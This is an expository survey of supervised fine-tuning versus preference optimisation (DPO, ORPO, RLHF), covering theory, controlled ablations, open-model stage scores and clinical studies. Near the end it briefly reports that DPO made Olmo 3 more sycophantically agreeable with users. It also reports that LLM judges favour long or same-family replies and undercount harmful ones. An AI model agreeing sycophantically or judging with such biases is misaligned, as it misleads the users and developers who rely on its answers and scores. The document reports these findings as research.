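SFT teaches a model to reproduce the mix of replies in its examples. If 10% of the doctors in the data diagnose a headache without asking anything, a perfectly trained SFT model will do so 10% of the time. If asking first earns a reward 0.2 higher and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model that DPO aims for raises the odds of asking from 9 to 1 to about 67 to 1, and immediate diagnoses fall to 1.5%. A developer who can recognise those replies could also delete them before SFT, so this argument for a second stage is strongest for faults that the model introduces itself.

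The general version compares two divergences from a distribution $p$ of good replies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, is large if the model gives too little probability to any kind of reply that $p$ contains, so minimising it spreads probability widely. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, is large if the model generates replies that $p$ lacks, so minimising it can concentrate probability on one good kind of reply and leave out the others. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proves that supervised training on stored replies minimises the forward divergence and that on-policy reinforcement learning minimises a regularised form of the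 reverse divergence. DPO does neither exactly, but it also tends to concentrate probability, and Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is the harmful form of this.

Both divergences are zero when $\pi = p$, so the distinction would disappear with unlimited data, training and model capacity. It matters most when good replies are rare under the SFT model. When Tajwar and colleagues rewarded short replies, which their SFT model seldom wrote, DPO clearly beat SFT on the chosen replies. The two methods did about equally well when replies of average length were rewarded.

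### Training on the model's own replies

As Stiennon and colleagues noted, an SFT model in use continues its own text, so it may develop faults that no doctor's transcript contains, such as repeating a question the patient has already answered. Pairs of responses sampled from the SFT model can include those faults, and a doctor who rates the faulty responses lower adds information that the original examples lacked.

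The case is weaker if a reward model scores the replies. A reward model contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was fitted to, and using it to score new replies adds none. Yet Tajwar et al. found that, even with a learned reward model, frequent sampling from the current model still helped when the best replies were rare, though it made little difference when they were common.

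### When a reward model should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalise the information argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF gives the same model as fitting the language model directly to the same preference pairs by maximum likelihood, as DPO does.

The proof starts from the fact that every language model defines a reward, the log-probability it assigns to a whole reply. If the reward model can represent exactly these functions, the best-fitting reward is $r(y) = \log \hat\pi(y)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the model that direct fitting would have found. In the simplest version, reinforcement learning maximises reward plus entropy, and its solution is

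$$\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)} = \hat\pi(y)$$

so the detour through a reward model ends where direct fitting does. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every step.
- One score per reply explains people's choices, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- In the version with a reference model, the language model can represent the ideal solutions.

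It needs no assumption about the number of pairs or how varied they are.

"Likelihood" here means the likelihood of people's *comparisons*, so the theorem doesn't make RLHF equivalent to SFT on good replies. A separate result does concern SFT. Suppose a builder uses expert replies as the chosen ones and fresh samples from the current model as the rejected ones, with a linear loss in place of DPO's sigmoid. The average push on the rejected side is then zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

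$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

This leaves the SFT gradient. Ordinary DPO weights its pairs unequally and reuses stored replies, so the equality is approximate at best. Still, builders who pair each expert reply with an unjudged draft may get something closer to extra SFT than they expect.

### Judging and producing

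In practice the two routes do not give the same model. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same SFT checkpoint, human comparisons and DPO loss for both. In the online version, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries per post, and the best and worst became a new pair. GPT-4o judged the online models better by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points across the amounts of preference data tested.

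The favoured explanation for RLHF's advantage over DPO is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks seem to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a good reward model but not a good policy. RLHF trains the reward model first, then searches only for policies that score well under it. DPO has to learn the policy directly from the comparisons, which is harder. With enough comparisons, the advantage should disappear.

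Several experiments support this account. Reward models much smaller than the writing model picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones did. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for new samples barely helped, which counts against the idea that online training does better only because it sees more text. The researchers also removed the gap between judging and writing in two ways. Online training gained at most about 1 point when summaries were two words long, and nothing when the score counted words shared with a human reference summary, which a judge would have to memorise. These experiments all used one kind of task, and the researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals.

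The explanation favours reward models over DPO, so it offers little support to a small medical or tutoring team that chose DPO for its simplicity. Such a team can still benefit because people also find it easier to judge answers than to write them. A doctor can quickly choose between two drafts, and the model learns from that choice through the preference labels.

### Why SFT usually comes first

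Preference training works poorly on replies that the reference model would almost never write. If a doctor's reply has a log-probability 40 lower than a rival reply's, then with $\beta = 0.1$ its reward must be higher by 4 for the ideal model to make the two equally likely, which means people would have to prefer it about 98% of the time. A base model that answers patients' questions with more questions will often give doctors' replies such low probabilities, and SFT raises these probabilities before preference training starts.

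Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, formalise this requirement as coverage. A reference model covers a policy $\pi$ (a possible trained model) if some constant $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and reply } y$$

"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" proves that offline methods such as DPO can guarantee a good result only if the training data covers the replies of every policy under consideration. Online RLHF needs this coverage only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, because it measures that divergence on replies from the model being trained.

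A small example shows how DPO can fail. Suppose the reference model produces replies A and B equally often and never produces C, and people prefer A to B 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when A is nine times as likely as B. A model that produces A 90% of the time and B 10% satisfies this, but so does one that produces A 0.9% of the time, B 0.1% and C 99%. The second model's KL divergence from the reference is infinite, but the DPO loss doesn't reflect this because DPO never samples from the model being trained.

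Full coverage in the literal sense is impossible. If a policy may put all its probability on any one reply, $C$ must be at least the number of possible replies, which is $10^{125}$ for 25 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. DPO works despite this because networks generalise from replies in the data to similar ones outside it. Song and colleagues show that this generalisation can make likelihood displacement useful when the lost probability goes to better replies outside the pairs.

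Coverage also doesn't require much SFT. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested SFT on different fractions of a general chat dataset, followed by preference training. With 5 to 10% of the dataset, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score. A field whose language is further from the pre-training text may need more.

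### How the second stage can undo the first

The DPO stage trains only on preference pairs, whose prompts may differ from the SFT prompts. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) evaluate a model by a weighted sum of both losses, $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$. They prove that for some data sets, training on one loss and then the other leaves this sum a fixed distance above its minimum, however long each stage runs. Alternating between the losses shrinks that distance to zero at a rate of about $\log T / \sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

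The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. For the usual order, the evidence is an experiment on Llama-3-8B. With equal training on each objective, the sequential model's replies beat the reference replies in 65.6% of comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo, while the win rates for three joint training methods were 84.2 to 86.1%. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, hardly differed.

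This gap probably overstates the problem for domain models. The SFT examples were detailed GPT-4 answers, while the preference pairs came from older and more casual dialogue. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model began "Lures for fish. And stuff." It had apparently picked up the style of the preference data, while the judge preferred GPT-4's style. The joint methods also had a stopping rule that the sequential one lacked. If both data sets come from the same clinic, the second stage should undo less of what the first one taught.

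Specialised data doesn't seem to cause forgetting in itself. *CapTrack* (2026) compared SFT and DPO on legal data with the same training on equal amounts of general data, and found no consistent advantage for the general data. For example, refusals of unsafe requests got worse with general data, while output formatting improved. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tested another proposed remedy, averaging the weights of models from before and after training, and reports that it did not work.

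### Training on both objectives at once

The joint methods differ mainly in how they schedule the two losses. Fernando and colleagues tested one that computes both at every step, which took up to 58% longer than sequential training. Their ALRIGHT method reduces computation by picking one loss at random for each step, and MAXRIGHT picks whichever is further from its best value. All three can use separate data for each loss.

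Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), the method that Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced, merges the stages completely. It starts from a base model, uses only preference pairs and needs no reference model. Let $P(y)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities of a reply's tokens. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

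The term $-\log P(y_w)$ is the SFT loss on the chosen reply, averaged over its tokens. The other term trains the model to prefer the chosen reply, as DPO does, but compares the two replies' odds directly, without a frozen copy of the model. Suppose $P$ is 0.20 for the chosen reply and 0.14 for the rejected one, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Hong's group used for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The SFT term is then about 1.6 and the preference term about 0.05. The gradient pushes the rejected reply's average log-probability down only about 4% as hard as it pushes the chosen reply's up. ORPO at this setting is SFT with a mild penalty on the rejected reply, which Hong and colleagues argue is sufficient.

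ORPO's results looked strong in the original paper. On AlpacaEval 2, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 model scored 6.35% with ORPO and 0.78% with SFT followed by DPO. But the baselines were probably poorly tuned, because the paper's Llama-2 model trained with SFT and DPO produced text the researchers couldn't evaluate. Gorbatovski and colleagues later moved ORPO's SFT term into a separate first stage and added a $\beta$ parameter to the preference term. Both changes improved ORPO, but after careful tuning none of the methods they compared beat DPO. The SFT term may have been partly redundant, since the odds of the chosen reply already include its probability.

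ORPO also can't use examples that lack a rejected reply. A clinic with 70,000 recorded conversations and 2,000 preference pairs would have to leave out most of its data or run SFT on it first, which brings back the two stages. ORPO suits developers whose data is mostly preference pairs, and researchers have applied it to therapy dialogue.

### Predictions that experiments can check

These arguments lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

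- Preference training should gain most where good replies are hard to write but easy to compare, as with an explanation pitched at the right level for a pupil. It should gain least where judging a reply takes as much knowledge as writing it, as with a rare drug interaction.
- When DPO and further SFT use the same chosen replies, DPO should have its largest advantage if those replies are no better than the model's own.
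- If the SFT model already gives good replies most of the time, a second stage should change little.
- Pairs sampled from the SFT model and judged by experts should correct more of its faults than pairs written by other models.
- Plausible rejected replies should teach more than obviously bad ones, unless displacement cancels the benefit. Experimenters would need to measure the chosen reply's probability as well as the model's accuracy.
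- DPO from a base model should do worse than DPO after even a short round of SFT, and the difference should grow with the distance between the field's dialogue and ordinary text.
- Skills learned in SFT should fade more during the second stage when the preference pairs come from a different source or reward a different kind of reply.

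## Controlled experiments that separate the two stages

Suppose a fine-tuned tutoring model explains fractions better than the original model. The improvement could come from SFT, from preference optimisation, or from more training on better examples. Experimenters can tell these causes apart only by training several versions of the model.

### Five models to compare

A full comparison needs five models, all tested on the same questions.

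| Model | What it contributes to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Starting model, with no further training | Shows how much of the final score the builder inherited, which may be most of it for an instruct model |
| SFT only | Shows the total change during the second stage, whatever its cause |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen replies for the same number of steps | Shows whether extra training or new examples explain that change |
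| Preference training only | Shows whether the SFT stage was necessary |
| SFT, then preference training | Gives the result that needs explaining |

The continued-SFT model matters most, because a preference stage adds training steps, supplies new replies that a stronger model often wrote, and penalises the rejected replies, all at the same time. Only the penalty is specific to preference optimisation. If continued SFT on the chosen replies scores as well as DPO, the builder gained nothing by collecting the rejected replies.

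Each version also needs the same search for good settings. If an experimenter tries ten learning rates for DPO and only one for SFT, DPO has more chances to score well by luck. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a fairer procedure. The researchers chose DPO settings and checkpoints by win rate against the SFT baseline on held-out prompts, without looking at scores from AlpacaEval, their final test. For their modified versions of DPO, they report averages and spreads over three training seeds, which control random details such as the order of the data.

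### How LLM judges mislead

LLM judges tend to rate longer replies higher. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, shows how this affects training data. In a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model judged, the chosen reply was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs learns to write more, and a judge with the same bias then scores it higher. The Olmo team limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat data. AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled score that corrects for this bias during testing.

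Judges may also favour text from their own model family. For example, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in Fernando and colleagues' experiment probably favoured the models that kept GPT-4's style. It is safer to take the judge from one developer and the chosen replies from another.

The risk is greatest when one model both labels the training pairs and scores the results, since a higher score may then show only that the trained model has learned the labeller's preferences. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, used GPT-4 for both jobs in a study of harmful replies in six languages. They also paid native speakers to check a sample. The speakers and GPT-4 ranked the four models in the same order, but GPT-4 substantially underestimated how often they gave harmful replies. The speakers found roughly twice as many harmful replies from the fine-tuned models as GPT-4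 did (25.6% against 11.2% for the SFT model).

A judged score can also rise while performance on other tests falls. When the Olmo team replaced an older preference set with one built from newer models and a newer GPT judge, the judged AlpacaEval score rose from 35.2 to 47.5, but the average of the other eight tests, all of which a program can mark, fell by more than 1.5 points.

### Why one run is weak evidence

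A model's score changes from one evaluation to the next because the model samples its replies at random. The Olmo team tested each of 14 models three times, and the standard deviation averaged 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, 1.5 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 0.2 on MMLU. Two AlpacaEval tests of the same model would therefore differ by more than 1.7 points about a third of the time. These figures exclude the further variation that comes from retraining with a different seed.

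*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions in a sweep of 100 runs. At the usual 5% significance threshold, one in 20 useless variants would look like an improvement by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold, and none of the 20 beat the original DPO. Some training methods also ranked differently on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a ranking from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

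### How to divide a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments to find out how best to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference optimisation. They tested totals of 100 to 20,000 examples and allocated 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0% of each total to SFT. Their main models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and they repeated the experiment on smaller models from both families.

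The study covers four tasks. GPT-4o judged summaries of Reddit posts and general helpfulness by comparing the model's reply with a reference reply. The researchers measured instruction following and school mathematics using tests with checkable answers. On each task, the two stages used data of the same origin, either human or synthetic. No prompt appeared in both stages, because reusing prompts had given worse results in early experiments.

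The main results were:

- With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best.
- With larger budgets, a larger preference share generally gave better results, provided that SFT kept some of the budget.
- On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share matched 20,000 examples with a 75% share.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from replies marked good or bad without pairing them, gave a similar pattern to DPO.

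In mathematics, even the best split beat SFT alone only modestly.

These results are good evidence about which data to buy, and they are unlikely to come from a lucky run because they hold across budgets and two model families. But the SFT-only models were given more examples of the original SFT kind, rather than the chosen replies from the preference pairs, so the study doesn't show whether imitating those replies would have worked as well. Equal numbers of examples also don't mean equal amounts of text, because each preference pair contains two replies.

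The summary test also limits how well SFT can score, but not preference training. The SFT examples and the reference summaries come from the same human-written collection, so a model that imitated it perfectly would win about half its comparisons. GPT-4o was told that the summary should be no more than two or three sentences long, which should at least have limited its bias towards longer summaries.

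The researchers then dropped the assumption that both kinds of example cost the same. With GPT-4o as the annotator, an SFT example for mathematics cost $0.0023 and a preference example $0.0011. For human annotators, they cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written reply and $0.67 for a comparison. They also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending most of the money on SFT was best only when the budget was small or when writing a reply cost much less than comparing two.

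These prices favour preference data in specialised fields, where choosing a reply is usually quicker than writing one. But the threshold of 1,000 examples favours SFT for many small projects. On this evidence, a clinic that can afford 600 expert annotations would do best to use them all for SFT. The threshold may be lower for a builder who starts from an instruct model, since its developer has already trained it with a round of SFT.

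### The cold-start problem

Models with no SFT did poorly, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. DPO alone improved the smaller base models little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summaries and instruction following, but only modestly at mathematics.

To find the cause, the researchers read 50 answers to school mathematics problems from each of several models. The base model often gave only a word or a phrase, even when instructed to show step-by-step working in a set format. After preference training on 10,000 examples, it showed some working more often, but it still didn't follow the format and its accuracy hardly improved.

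Moving 10% of that budget to SFT fixed the problem. The model learned the format from 1,000 worked solutions, and the remaining preference examples then improved its accuracy. Across the study, putting less than 10% of the budget into SFT before preference optimisation raised results on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually, probably because a base model's ordinary replies are already closer to what that task requires. Both results fit the coverage argument.

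### Imitating the chosen replies instead

Aakanksha and colleagues tested SFT on the preferred replies, first alone and then with DPO added. They started from an instruction-tuned version of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, and used about 35,000 training examples, 15% of them about safety. SFT alone cut harmful output by 56.6%, and the resulting model won 67.4% of comparisons with the starting model on general questions. With DPO added, the reduction in harmful output was 54.7% and the win rate was 71%.

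Imitation therefore accounted for all of the safety gain and most of the gain in general quality. The general test had 200 prompts, each in six languages. DPO's advantage of 3.6 points would be about two standard errors if all 1,200 comparisons were independent, but translations of the same prompt are not fully independent. The advantage may also partly reflect extra training, because the two-stage model had a second round of training and no model had two rounds of SFT.

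In the same study, DPO without the SFT stage won only 48% of comparisons, so it was no better than the starting model, even though that model could already follow instructions. SFT on a randomly chosen reply from each pair reduced harm less than SFT on the preferred reply, by 7.4% in the main data mixture and 12.2% when all the data concerned safety. The preference labels were therefore useful for choosing SFT examples, even without preference optimisation.

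Which of the two recipes was safer also depended on the training data. When the safety examples covered only harms specific to one culture, adding DPO lowered the share of harmful replies to prompts about globally recognised harms from 11.0% to 8.0%. When the examples covered both kinds of harm, the share was 12.6% after SFT and 12.9% after DPO.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the continued-SFT control more directly. They started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 and used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model ranked five replies to each prompt, and the best was the chosen reply in every version. The scores are averages of three runs with different seeds.

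| Training after the SFT checkpoint | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| More SFT on the best replies | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO against the current model's own replies | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO against the worst stored replies | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

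Continued SFT and DPO against the model's own replies gave nearly the same results, as the researchers had predicted. They prove that if the rejected replies always come from the model in training, and $\beta$ is small, the DPO gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big]$$

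This is SFT on the chosen replies with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. It extends Swamy and colleagues' result for a linear loss to the loss builders use.

The last row of the table is less favourable to plain imitation. Ordinary DPO was barely ahead of continued SFT on AlpacaEval, but it scored 3.2 points higher on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval (which checks explicit instructions such as a word limit) and 5.1 on TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions). Imitating the best replies improved neither MMLU nor IFEval. These results suggest that the model learned something useful from the rejected replies, which a builder who looked only at the judged score would miss.

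Still, the chosen replies mattered more than the rejected ones. When Pan and colleagues varied the chosen reply and kept the worst reply as the rejected one, the AlpacaEval score ranged from 25.8 to 36.5. The range narrowed to between 33.6 and 36.5 when they varied the rejected reply and kept the best reply as the chosen one. In a separate test with identical chosen replies, widening the quality gap between the two replies added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

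The Olmo team ran the same control on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and got a very different result. The chosen replies came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The SFT checkpoint averaged 70.3 on ten tests. More SFT on the chosen replies lowered the average to 64.5, with a drop on every test, while DPO raised it to 72.9. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the SFT checkpoint scored 67.0, continued SFT 55.1 and DPO 72.6. DPO scored lower than continued SFT only on IFEval, at 75.2 against 76.0.

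Much of the disagreement probably arises because Tülu 3's checkpoint had more left to learn by imitation than the Olmo model. The Tülu 3 checkpoint scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval and could learn a great deal from the best of five replies. The Olmo model had already trained on about 2.3 million examples with worked reasoning, many of them filtered for correct answers, and its developers think the new replies were weaker than those examples. The teacher, the large Qwen3 model, averaged 83.2 on the same tests, well above the student, so imitation can fail even when the teacher is stronger. Unsuitable training settings could also have contributed to such a broad drop.

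Most specialised models are closer to the Tülu 3 case. A builder with 3,000 tutoring dialogues could probably still improve the model with more SFT, so SFT on the chosen replies is a cheap test to run before paying for more comparisons.

### Small gains and a clear loss for DPO

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found almost no gain from adding DPO after SFT. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The best SFT checkpoint reached 89.87% accuracy on the development set, and DPO from that checkpoint reached 90.05%. DPO without SFT reached 89.46%.

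The difference of 0.18 points is about 73 of 40,430 question pairs, close to the standard error of a single score (0.15 points), and it comes from one run of each version. Feng and Yang also chose the DPO settings on the same development set and gave DPO six further passes through the data, while the SFT run stopped one pass after its best checkpoint. They treat the differences as descriptive.

The task also makes the two stages almost identical. The correct label is the chosen reply and the wrong label is the rejected one. Let $d$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. With only two labels, the SFT loss equals $-\log \sigma(d)$. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model and equals $-\log \sigma(\beta d)$, with $\beta = 0.2$ in the main runs. The second stage was therefore more SFT with a rescaled loss, which also explains why DPO did well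 without a first stage. The result is weak evidence about dialogue, where the rejected reply can add information that the chosen reply lacks.

Their second task was closer to ordinary text generation. GPT-2 continued Shakespeare's sonnets after training on 131 of them. DPO on 97 pairs, with Shakespeare's lines as the chosen replies and the model's own as the rejected ones, raised the overlap with the original text by 0.19 points. That is less than the standard deviation of the SFT model's score across sets of samples, which was 0.28. Using more pairs from fewer poems brought no improvement. The small dataset and a measure that rewards copying the original both favoured SFT.

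In *Better Than Your Teacher*, a study of game-playing agents, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) found a large difference in favour of SFT. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. After SFT on demonstrations, the model completed 68.6% of 140 test games. GPT-4o, which had access to every object's location, then corrected the model's steps in failed games. Each correction formed a preference pair with the step it replaced.

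One round of SFT with the corrections raised the success rate to 96.4%, while DPO raised it to only 74.3%, with $\beta$ at either 0.1 or 0.01. On unfamiliar games, SFT reached 91.0% and DPO at most 71.6%. The comparison was unequal because the SFT model was retrained on the demonstrations and corrections together, while DPO used only the new corrections.

The unequal data probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Choudhury and Sodhi also tried KTO with zero weight on bad examples, so that it learned only from the corrected steps, and it reached 87.1%. They suggest that SFT uses a correction more strongly because it treats the corrected step as better than every alternative, while DPO treats it as better than only one. DPO may also have acted mostly on the mistaken steps, although they did not measure this.

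Some builders of medical and tutoring models have this kind of data because their experts rewrite the model's faulty replies. They should try SFT on the rewrites before using them as the chosen replies in preference pairs.

### Scores after each stage in open pipelines

Developers of open general-purpose models publish checkpoints after each stage, so anyone can follow a model's scores through training. Tülu 3 was an early example. Pan and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of what DPO added at that time, although they used their own preference pairs. The AlpacaEval score nearly tripled, and MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K rose by 2.7 to 3.6 points.

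In the November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) still lists the three kinds of training used in Tülu 3 (SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) as the main methods. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement dates the first models to 20 November 2025 and the 3.1 update to 12 December. The small models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, are base models, so they have no post-training stages to compare.

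*Olmo 3* gives scores for models that answer directly (Instruct) and for models that first write out their reasoning (Think). Each cell shows the score after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B (3.1) | Think 32B (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.2 |
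| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 86.4 |
| IFEval | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 93.8 |
| Safety | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 83.6 |

DPO raised the judged chat score in all three models, by 9.5 to 27.5 points. It did little to improve IFEval scores and lowered safety by 3.2 points in the larger Instruct model. Reinforcement learning then improved mathematics and instruction following but reversed some of DPO's gain in chat score, and all of it in the Think model.

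Comparing scores after each stage doesn't establish why a model improved. The Instruct models' DPO stage used about 260,000 prompts, and much of its data paired a strong model's replies with a weak model's. The table has no row for SFT on the strong model's replies alone. The large gains in mathematics may also partly reflect longer written reasoning, since the Olmo team found that limiting reply length during DPO lowered mathematics scores. The team still preferred the shorter replies when reading them, and the models trained with this limit later gained more from reinforcement learning.

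The team also tested DPO and reinforcement learning separately and together on the 7-billion-parameter Think model. The average score over ten tests was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. DPO added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 when reinforcement learning followed, so reinforcement learning did not make it redundant. Each average comes from a single evaluation.

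DPO also did more than make the model repeat its best existing answers. The researchers gave both models up to 32 attempts at each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. The DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model, although its replies were less varied. If DPO had only made the SFT model's frequent solutions more likely, this advantage should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew.

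More preference data did not always help. With pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles levelled off or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while competition mathematics scores kept improving. The team therefore tuned the amount of data, and builders of specialised models can do the same by testing several checkpoints from one DPO run.

Better SFT data can sometimes replace the later stages. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) measured how many factual claims in a model's replies were supported. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, DPO increased the number of supported claims but also the number of refusals, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims that were supported. The researchers also trained the Olmo 3 base model with SFT alone, on replies rewritten to match the model's existing knowledge. The resulting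 model had a higher share of supported claims than any of Ai2's three checkpoints, and about as many supported claims in total.

General test suites can also miss harmful changes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not reverse the increase.

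## Comparisons in clinical tasks and medical dialogue

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on four kinds of clinical work. This tests more directly whether DPO will help with a hospital's own messages and notes, which AlpacaEval and MMLU scores can't show.

They began with two instruct models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each task they ran SFT at several settings, kept the checkpoint that did best on a separate development set, and ran DPO from that checkpoint. The chosen replies were the same answers that SFT had used, so the rejected replies were the only new material in the second stage. The tasks were:

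- **Simple classification.** The model decides whether a patient has a urinary tract infection or only white blood cells in the urine. GPT-4 wrote the case descriptions and three physicians corrected them. The rejected reply is the wrong diagnosis.
- **Clinical reasoning.** The model answers questions from US medical licensing exams without seeing the options. The rejected reply is one of the exam's wrong options, picked at random.
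- **Summarisation.** The model condenses a synthetic discharge note into two or three sentences. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and a small Llama 2 model wrote the rejected ones.
- **Triage.** The model reads real messages from patients at Stanford clinics and decides whether each is urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer. The rejected reply is the wrong label.

Each cell below gives the score before training, after SFT and after DPO. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

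| Task | Llama3 8B | Mistral 7B | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning (% correct) | 7 → 28 → 36 | 22 → 33 → 40 | At least two physicians graded each answer |
| Triage by provider (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 or 0.58 → 0.66 | One physician's labels |
| Triage by urgency (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 | One physician's labels |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 | GPT-4's ratings |
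| Simple classification (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 | Physicians' labels |

DPO beat SFT by a statistically significant margin in seven of the ten comparisons. Savage and colleagues set their significance threshold at P = 0.01 to correct for testing five tasks. Correcting for all ten comparisons would lower it to 0.005, and all seven results would still be significant.

The reasoning result is the most convincing, because physicians graded the answers and the first two graders agreed on 97.2% of them. On the 410 test questions, DPO's gain of 7 or 8 points is about 30 more correct answers from each model. The summary result is the weakest, because GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and also rated the models' summaries, so a model could gain 0.1 points just by writing more like GPT-4.

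Mistral's provider triage score after SFT is 0.52 in the abstract but 0.58 in the main text. The lower figure seems more likely, since the text also reports that SFT did not significantly change the starting score of 0.49 (P > 0.99). DPO added 0.14 if the lower figure is correct, or 0.08 if the higher one is.

DPO took about two to four times as much computing time as SFT. On one data-centre graphics processor, 1,000 training steps on the classification task took 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO. For summaries, SFT took 50 minutes and DPO took 160. At this scale, the extra computation costs little compared with a physician's time.

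### Whether DPO gave the models deeper comprehension

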